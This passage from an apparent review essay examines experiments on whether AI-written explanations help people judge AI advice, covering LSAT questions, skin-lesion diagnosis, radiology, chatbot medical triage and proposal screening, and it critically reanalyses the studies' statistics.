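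People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either other group. The length of the traces may be the reason, but this group also had a different model, and its answer was hidden behind a button. The two models were right equally often on these problems, but they may have made different kinds of error or written in different styles. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people because it gave them a chance to think before they saw the answer. But it could also have harmed them if some tried to work out the AI's answer from a long trace and got it wrong.

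Every group overestimated its score, and people's estimates were almost unrelated to how well they had done. The full-trace group's estimates were no higher than the other groups', but it overestimated the most because it solved fewer problems. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates but not for solving more problems, which may have made them less motivated to check the AI's answers.

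The researchers also asked people how they had used the AI. About 35% of the full-trace group had relied on it for answers with little checking, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group had worked out an answer themselves and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. One in ten people in the full-trace group found the traces a burden. One participant called the replies "so incredibly long", and another asked the AI to shorten them.

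People who found the chat more interesting and enjoyable also tended to overestimate their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake a pleasant, fluent exchange for a sign that they are doing well. Their data fit this idea, but participants rated the chat after finishing all the problems, so they may have enjoyed it more because they believed they had done well.

The layout of the reasoning may matter, as well as its length. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's work on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. One was a plain series of steps, while others gave a plan before carrying it out or divided the problem into smaller ones. The researchers inserted a single error, such as a wrong calculation, into some of the texts and asked people to find it.

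People preferred the plans and the divided problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. Comparisons across all the tasks need some caution because Lim and colleagues put errors into only two of the six formats for the factual questions. A tidy layout may still make readers think somebody has already checked the work.

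### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues found no benefit from explanations in one task and a large benefit in another. In the first task, students saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose which of eight options completed the pattern. The researchers assigned 20 students to each of five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten.

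Students without AI help solved 25% of the puzzles. Those with AI help solved between 54% and 61%, whether they saw only the AI's answer or also saw an explanation in words, a heatmap or the probability of each option. The differences among these four groups were not significant. A student who always followed the AI would have solved 60%.

The groups seemed to differ more in error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. It was 16.2% (13 recoveries) with explanations in words and 37.5% (30 recoveries) with probabilities. This is not strong evidence that fluent reasons hide mistakes, because each group faced only 80 wrong answers in total and the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also had different puzzles, and the answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one group and a specialised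 image model for the other. Cohen and colleagues originally called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*, but its current title refers to different strategies for different tasks.

Their smaller puzzle study, with 27 students, doesn't show that explanations hid the AI's mistakes either. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 34% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%.

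The results were very different for the LSAT questions, which had four options. Each of the four groups again had 20 students and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
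| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with seeing only the AI's answers. About 16 of these points came from students following more of the AI's right answers, and the other 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. The AI was right 60% of the time, and students who saw only its answers could have gained 11.5 points by always following them. The rest of the gain required students to tell right answers from wrong ones. No other group was more accurate than the AI.

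The increase in accuracy was statistically significant. The result for error recovery is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for both, which suggests a copying error. Even with the best explanations, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

### Why two LSAT experiments disagree

Fernandes and colleagues used the same kind of question and also gave people GPT-5's answers, but the model's summaries did not improve people's scores.

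| | Cohen and colleagues | Fernandes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 20 | 183 to 189 |
| Participants | University students in science and engineering | American adults recruited online |
| AI's accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Reasons shown | One or two sentences on every option | Summary of the reasoning, or a full trace |
| When the reasons appeared | With the answer | With the answer (summary) or before it (trace) |
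| Further questions to the AI | No | Yes |
| Reward | For each right answer | For estimating one's own score |
| Accuracy with the answer only | 48.5% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy with reasons | 72.5% | 61.1% (summary), 54.6% (trace) |

The AI's accuracy can explain little of the difference. Explanations would still have raised the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' students by 23 points if the AI had been right only half the time and the students had followed and corrected it at the same rates. When the reasons appeared is not a good explanation either, because GPT-5's summaries came with the answer and still brought no gain.

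How accurate each group was without explanations may matter more. The students who saw only an answer rejected more than a third of the AI's right answers and scored well below the AI. The American adults who saw only an answer scored well above the AI, so they had less to gain from reasons to trust it. The students also had a stronger incentive to read closely, since they were paid for right answers.

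The participants' English could also have affected the results. Cohen and colleagues ran their study mainly from Israeli universities and required participants to know enough English to take part, but did not test them on it. Many of the students were probably reading difficult questions in a second language, and ChatGPT-5's explanations may have helped them understand the options by restating each one in a sentence or two. Nearly all the participants in the other experiment were native English speakers, who would have gained less from a restatement.

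The content of the explanations is another likely cause. For the LSAT, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe every option and how it related to the argument, so students could compare each comment with the text. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to explain the option it thought best. The helpful explanations therefore resembled Palod and colleagues' dual explanations in giving readers more than a case for the AI's answer.

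One earlier result counts against this explanation. When Bansal and colleagues showed people expert arguments for the two LSAT answers the AI rated most likely, people did no better than when they saw an argument for only one. But those experts had written a supporting argument for each answer, including the wrong ones. Two persuasive arguments may leave a reader undecided, whereas she can check a plain comment on how each option fits the question. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment, and students in their study did only slightly better with these explanations than with the answer alone.

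A gain of 24 points is too large to be due to chance, but with 20 students in a group, the true effect could be considerably smaller. An experiment that gave the same kind of participants either a summary or a comment on every option, both from the same model, would show whether the content made the difference. For the headache, the comments would be one sentence each on calling 999, booking an appointment and waiting at home, with the symptoms that would make each the right choice.

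## Medical experiments with lay people and clinicians

If a chatbot commented separately on calling 999, booking an appointment and waiting at home, the woman with the headache would still have to decide which comment fitted her case. A doctor would find that much easier. Several experiments on medical decisions have tested how explanations affect lay people, medical students and doctors, whose medical knowledge differs greatly.

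### Melanoma or harmless mole

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians (the American equivalent of GPs). *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, with and without the AI's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten of the 12 (83.3%), close to its usual accuracy.

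Everyone saw the AI's prediction. One group saw it with only the AI's confidence, and the others also saw one of three explanations:

- a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a few bullet points by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images

Another model made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and that model's prediction, whether right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had no information about how the other model had reached its prediction.

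| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Averaged over the four groups, lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. They would have reached 83.3% by copying the AI's answer every time. The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if the displays mainly made people more willing to follow the AI.

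The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with GPT-4V's explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Neither the extra gain from right advice (p = 0.18) nor the extra loss from wrong advice (p = 0.11) was statistically significant on its own, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

GPT-4V more often applied a vague criterion to a borderline feature than invented a feature, which it rarely did. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the shape of one half did not match the other. A lay person who checked this would have seen an uneven mole. To spot the mistake, she would have needed to know that harmless moles can be uneven too, which the explanation did not mention.

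Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained more from GPT-4V's text than from heatmaps or similar photographs. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4V's text was the most persuasive of the poor explanations when the AI was right.

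### How accurate the AI has to be

If the AI is right about ten of 12 photographs, GPT-4V's explanations raise accuracy by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.6 points. By the same calculation, the prediction alone raises it by 4.7 points. Wrong advice lowers accuracy more than right advice raises it, but right advice is five times as common. In Zewe's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, also attributes the overall benefit to the accuracy of the AI they had trained.

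A less accurate AI would lower the expected change. If p is the AI's accuracy, the expected change is 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) with GPT-4V's explanation and 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p) with the prediction alone.

| AI's accuracy | Bare prediction | With GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 points | −3.9 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.6 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

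The two lines cross at an AI accuracy of about 57.5%. Below that, lay people would do worse with the explanation than with the bare prediction, but either would leave them less accurate than having no AI at all. The bare prediction starts to help at about 63%, and the prediction with an explanation at about 61%. So whenever this AI would be accurate enough to be worth showing to lay people, the explanation would raise their average accuracy further.

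The calculation assumes that the AI's accuracy doesn't change how people respond to its right or wrong advice. But someone who notices several strange predictions might stop trusting the rest. A weaker AI would also make mistakes on other photographs, including some that people find easy. The table is therefore most reliable near an accuracy of 83.3%, the only one that Xu and colleagues tested with lay people.

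It also treats all errors as equally bad. Across 1,000 photographs, adding GPT-4V's explanation to the prediction would produce about 40 more right answers when the AI was right and 11 more wrong answers when it was wrong. If each extra wrong answer did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra right answer did good, it would be better to show the prediction alone.

The harm could easily be that unequal with melanoma. Across all four displays, the AI improved people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points but made almost no difference on melanomas (half a point, not statistically significant). It mostly prevented false alarms, which cause worry and a trip to the doctor. A person who wrongly accepts that a melanoma is harmless may delay treatment for a cancer that can kill her, so the value of the explanation depends on how many of the 11 extra errors are missed melanomas.

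People at home do not have to name the disease, either. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their task may not reflect how lay people decide whether a mark on their skin needs medical attention. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu recommends that health AI help patients arrive at the clinic with observations, open questions and a clear idea of what is still uncertain. A patient unsure about a mole could prepare this way without deciding whether the AI is right.

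### Primary care physicians and medical students

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of many different skin diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. On average, the AI correctly diagnosed 79% of these photographs. GPT-4V again explained the AI's diagnosis, this time for a reader with basic knowledge of dermatology.

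Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, between 21 and 22 with heatmaps or similar photographs, and 17.7 with GPT-4V's explanations. The physicians did best with the form of advice that helped lay people least, but the 8-point difference between the prediction alone and GPT-4V's explanations was not statistically significant.

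When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. This is hard to establish because the physicians diagnosed only one photograph in nine correctly without the AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician could also have followed bad advice without lowering her score, by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

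A simpler explanation for the physicians' results is that they were cautious about all the advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, whereas copying the AI would have made it right roughly 80% of the time. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many physicians seem to have added the AI's suggestion to the list without putting it first. That is a reasonable way to treat advice one cannot fully check, but lay people did not have this option because they had to choose between melanoma and mole.

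The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians than the lay people are, because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. Deferential participants were about 7 percentage points less common among physicians than among students, and they were also less common among people who knew more about skin disease. These differences support the idea that expertise helps, but they are small, and on such a hard task a participant could count as deferential without following the AI.

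GPT-4V's explanations helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). When the AI was wrong, the explanations made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less well.

### Who decides first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made their own diagnosis, then saw the advice and could revise their diagnosis. The others saw the advice with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it after the advice had disappeared.

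The two groups' final accuracy was about the same, among both lay people and physicians. But the share of deferential participants was about 8 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the advice first, though this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who saw GPT-4V's explanations. In the article from Columbia, Xu describes this as particularly strong deference. The 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to only three or four people.

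Xu and colleagues recommend that people commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, although they did not find in their experiment that this order improved anyone's final answer. The precaution is sensible for doctors, who can form their own diagnosis, but a lay person's first guess may be worth little.

### Students who could change their minds by degrees

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, used a finer measure than the skin study, which counted each answer as either right or wrong. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 written cases each, with five possible diagnoses. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The more points they put on the right diagnosis, the more they earned. Half saw only the advice, and the others also saw reasons for it, such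 as the symptoms and blood results that pointed to the diagnosis.

GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases. When it was right, students put 87.4 points on the right diagnosis without reasons and 93.7 with them. When it was wrong, they put 14.3 points on the right diagnosis without reasons and 9.4 with them. Reasons therefore added 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong, for an average gain of about 3.3. If students always responded this way, reasons would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time.

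To find out how much the students trusted the advice, Khanna and colleagues worked backwards from their answers. Suppose a student puts b on a diagnosis, written as a fraction, before the AI recommends it. If the AI's accuracy is p and its errors fall equally on the other four diagnoses, she should then move to

b × p ÷ (b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p) ÷ 4)

A student who starts with 20 points on each diagnosis should put 73 on the one the AI recommends. If she puts 88 on it, she is behaving as if the AI were right 88% of the time.

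| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy implied by students' answers, no reasons | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy implied by students' answers, with reasons | 88.2% | 79.2% |

When the AI was right and gave reasons, students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. The paper's abstract reports this figure, but most of it was not due to the reasons, since students who saw no reasons overestimated the AI by 10.9 points in the same cases. Some of the remaining 4.3 points may be justified, because the AI was probably more reliable on easy cases, and a student who recognises an easy case is right to trust it more.

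Reasons raised the implied accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right and 3 when it was wrong. Much like the uninformative rationale A, they made the students trust all the advice a little more but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

A draft of *AI Transparency Paradox* shows that the average combines very different effects. When the AI was right, reasons gained 13.8 points for students who had started with the wrong diagnosis, but almost nothing for those who had started with the right one, since they already agreed with the AI. When the AI wrongly contradicted students who had started with the right diagnosis, the points they kept on that diagnosis fell from 35.7 without reasons to 21.3 with them.

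Students who were generally accurate but unsure of themselves lost the most when the AI was wrong, 12.4 points. They knew enough to resist a bad argument but lacked the confidence to do so. When the AI was right, they gained only 3.6 points. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, that is a net loss of about 0.7 points, although the draft's table shows a net gain of 1.0.

Khanna and colleagues also compared a single recommendation with a set of probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, showing probabilities alone led students to put more points on the right diagnosis than any other format did (18.2, compared with 10.4 for a single recommendation). Adding reasons to the probabilities cut this to 11.6. Adding a persuasive argument for the AI's most probable answer may therefore undo much of the benefit of showing its uncertainty.

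The paper proposes giving reasons selectively, for example only when the AI is confident enough. Based on students' average results, the AI would need to withhold reasons only when it had less than about a 44% chance of being right, if its stated confidence were accurate. This threshold would be higher if the harm from bad advice outweighed the benefit of good advice.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

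In both of these studies, reasons made wrong advice more damaging to at least some readers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) found a benefit without that harm. The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing each diagnosis without a list of options.

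A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice that GPT-4 had written in one of three forms:

- The standard advice gave one diagnosis, with a brief reason or none. It averaged 63 words.
- The step-by-step advice gave one diagnosis and a detailed argument for it, in about 189 words.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities, from most to least likely, with a short comment on each. It averaged 209 words.

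| | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| Step-by-step advice | +12.2 points | 80% |
| Differential diagnosis | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list |

Radiologists with the step-by-step advice also did 7.2 points better than those with the standard advice (p = 0.04) and 9.7 points better than those with the differential diagnosis. Length can't explain the success of the step-by-step advice, since the differential diagnoses were slightly longer.

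Part of the gain probably came from better diagnoses rather than better explanations. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly in the step-by-step form and 15 in the standard form. That one extra correct diagnosis could have added as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points if nine in ten radiologists followed it. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect by adjusting statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, and the step-by-step form kept its advantage. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they instead looked only at patients for whom all three forms were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second method excludes the patients for whom the form of the advice could matter most.

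The groups were also small, with 23 radiologists in the step-by-step group and 24 in the standard group. After the researchers adjusted for experience and similar characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The evidence for an advantage over no AI was stronger.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the detailed reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The figures support this only when the detailed reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis.

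| | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step advice | 91% to 94% | 30% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on the list) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those given the standard advice. They did better because they received more correct diagnoses and followed a larger share of them. They even followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with incorrect explanations, so they do not seem to have treated flaws in the explanation as a sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

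The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several possibilities, and students in the law-school experiment did well when ChatGPT-5 commented on every option. But the students' options always included the right answer, while GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis for a fifth of the patients. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. Comments on three courses of action would carry less of this risk for the woman with the headache, since calling 999, booking an appointment and waiting cover most of what she could do.

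### Why the results differ

Lay people followed more advice, both right and wrong, when it came with GPT-4V's explanations. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed more right advice but not more wrong advice. The findings therefore differ on whether giving reasons necessarily makes wrong advice more persuasive too, and this difference could have several causes.

Expertise is the most obvious difference between these groups. The radiologists worked in their own field, so if they read that a pattern on a scan suggested cancer, they knew what else could cause it. The primary care physicians were experienced doctors, but they were close to non-experts at identifying these skin diseases from a photograph. Some knowledge is not always enough, since reasons led many of the students in Khanna and colleagues' study to abandon their correct diagnosis.

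The studies also made different comparisons. In the skin study, some participants saw a prediction with no reasons. The standard advice in the radiology study often included a sentence or two of explanation, so Spitzer and colleagues mostly compared short reasons with long ones. Even the short reasons may have made wrong diagnoses more persuasive, in which case the longer ones would have added less harm.

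A third difference is whether readers could check the reasons. In the radiology study's main example, a 59-year-old woman has a painful blind eye, a mass behind it and more masses in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step advice correctly diagnoses a melanoma that began in the eye and spread. Most of its reasons repeat facts from the description, which any reader can confirm. One reason, under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", is that surgeons removed the eye. But according to the description, they did so partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, so the removal itself confirms nothing. A careful reader could notice this without looking at a scan.

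Checking the stated reason against the photograph of the uneven mole would have made the wrong answer look better, because the asymmetry was visible. The mistake was in how much weight to give it. A radiologist is trained to make that judgment for a scan, but the lay people had a one-page guide that listed asymmetry as a sign of melanoma.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested something similar by having 85 doctors and medical students read 80 chest X-rays each, with different kinds of explanation or none. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the AI's advice. They did harm when the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors, or when the advice was wrong but the explanation was factually correct. The second kind of mismatch resembles the case of the uneven mole. It never occurred with step-by-step reasons in the GPT-4 radiology study, because all four of GPT-4's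 wrong diagnoses came with incorrect explanations.

This makes checkability a plausible reason for the difference, but the radiologists' behaviour does not confirm it. If they had been checking the arguments, they should have followed wrong diagnoses less often when the reasons were detailed than when they were brief, and they did not. Their expertise is a simpler explanation, since they could reject a wrong diagnosis by looking at the scan, whatever reasons came with it.

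Other research on clinicians is more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that 23 of 34 studies that measured decisions reported a benefit, but only two of the six that looked at safety did. These counts don't show how large the benefits were, or whether clinicians would have done as well with the AI's answer alone. For example, in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians who used the tool to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces found its support useful, particularly when it agreed with them, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

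## Conversation trials and field studies of AI advice

In most experiments on AI advice, researchers give the AI the facts of the case and show participants a finished answer. The woman with the headache has to describe her symptoms herself, and she may leave out something important. She then has to find the useful part of a long reply and act on it. Some trials include these steps by letting people talk to a chatbot themselves or use AI advice in their work. Most of these trials can't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the AI gives its advice and reasons together.

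### Ten medical scenarios

Bean and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

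Participants imagined that they were the patient and chose the healthcare service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. They also explained their choice by naming every medical condition they considered relevant. This explanation counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, so it is only a rough test of comprehension.

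Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searched the web before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did without a person in between.

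| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

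Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, although even in the control group, fewer than half did so. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. The abstract says only that chatbot users were no better than the control group on either question. Across the trial, people chose the right service 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

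### What people left out

The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

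Two people given the scenario about a bleed around the brain sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent replies, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The other reply was still wrong, because the symptoms both people described can also be signs of meningitis.

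People also narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could explain the symptoms. A chatbot that answers only that question may never mention dangerous causes.

The models' own errors caused some of the loss. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant provided more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

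### What people kept

The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell between the model working alone and its conversations with participants, then fell by more between those conversations and the participants' answers. With GPT-4o, the first drop was 29 percentage points and the second at least 31. With Command R+, the drops were about 18 and at least 39 points. At best, about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one.

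The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Some participants judged the advice by how it sounded. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others checked the advice. One held back some symptoms and used them to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. Another, whose scenario described pain from a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it to the right conclusion. This participant could spot the error without medical training because the facts were in the scenario.

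The control group may have done better at naming conditions because a page such as the NHS's on headaches lets readers compare their symptoms with a fixed list, but Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation. The trial had no group that received a chatbot's advice without reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons helped people, misled them or made no difference. It also had no group that received no help, so chatbots may still be better than nothing for someone who would not otherwise look anything up.

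### From a condition to a course of action

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right service only 56.3% of the time. Someone who gave the chatbot every detail and followed its advice would therefore still have gone to the wrong service more than 40% of the time. Perfect communication could have raised the share of people who named a relevant condition by at least 60 percentage points, but the share who chose the right service by only about 12.

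The rest of the problem lay in getting from a likely condition to an action. For the woman with the headache, the name of the condition matters less than whether she goes to get care tonight. The choice between urgent primary care and A&E depends on how British health services work as well as on medicine, and a model could easily describe gallstones correctly without identifying which service a patient in Britain should use.

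People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although their choices were no better. However, people tended to be more confident in their choice of service when it was right.

Bean and colleagues used written scenarios instead of real patients to avoid putting anyone at risk. A real patient might describe her own pain more fully than pain she has read about, and could check for further symptoms if the chatbot asked. She might also be too frightened to read a long reply carefully. The researchers recommend more realistic trials only once chatbots do well in trials like this one.

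### Tests that missed the problem

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

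The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. In 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both higher than the rates for real participants.

The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing a service, real people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. Real people given the same scenario varied a great deal, but simulated patients nearly always behaved alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose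 the right service or none did.

All three chatbots ran on models from 2024, which newer ones have since surpassed. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better. More medical knowledge could have improved the choice of service, which the models often got wrong on their own, but it could have raised their own rate of naming a relevant condition by only about 5 percentage points.

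A chatbot that asks questions might recover some of the details people leave out, and participants in Sayres and colleagues' study liked being asked. But making correct suggestions more often may not be enough. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. To help them, it would also have had to make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

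### Screening proposals with and without a rationale

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, separated the AI's reasons from its advice. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) studied 72 experts and 156 community screeners as they judged 48 real proposals for improving access to healthcare. This was the first round of a competition, in which screeners decide whether a proposal is good enough to advance.

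GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues point out that the rationale did not reveal how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation.

The researchers' conclusions have changed as they analysed the experiment further.

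| Version | Effect of rationales on following the AI | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Screeners followed the AI 12 points more often on subjective criteria, with no difference on objective ones | Not among the main findings |
| 2025 | Screeners followed the AI more often | Both kinds of AI help beat no AI, and rationales were no better than bare recommendations |
| 2026 | Screeners followed the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection | Bare recommendations improved decisions, but rationales did not |

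The 2024 version could make rationales look helpful. In *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute described the condition with rationales as particularly effective, because screeners were more likely to follow the recommendations.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions, taking quality into account, and found that rationales increased reliance without improving decisions. It also found signs that screeners were rejecting unconventional proposals with high potential.

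The newest abstract is more critical. It appears in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* for a November 2026 talk by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers. It compares the screeners' decisions with those of independent experts and reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) explains that these were proposals the screeners rejected but the experts thought should advance. The researchers attribute the increase to screeners accepting a persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

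The versions differ on whether AI help with a rationale is better than no AI, but both later versions find that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no improvement. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists quality among the outcomes, so the researchers had planned to measure it from the start. They planned for around 400 participants, but the final experiment had fewer and may have been too small to detect a modest effect on quality.

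### More agreement but no better decisions

Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 60 proposals, of which 40 are weak and 20 are good. When screeners see only the recommendation, they reject 32 of the weak proposals and 10 of the good ones. When they also see a rationale, they reject 36 weak proposals and 14 good ones. They follow the AI in 50 cases instead of 42, but their accuracy is the same because they reject four more good proposals as well as four more weak ones.

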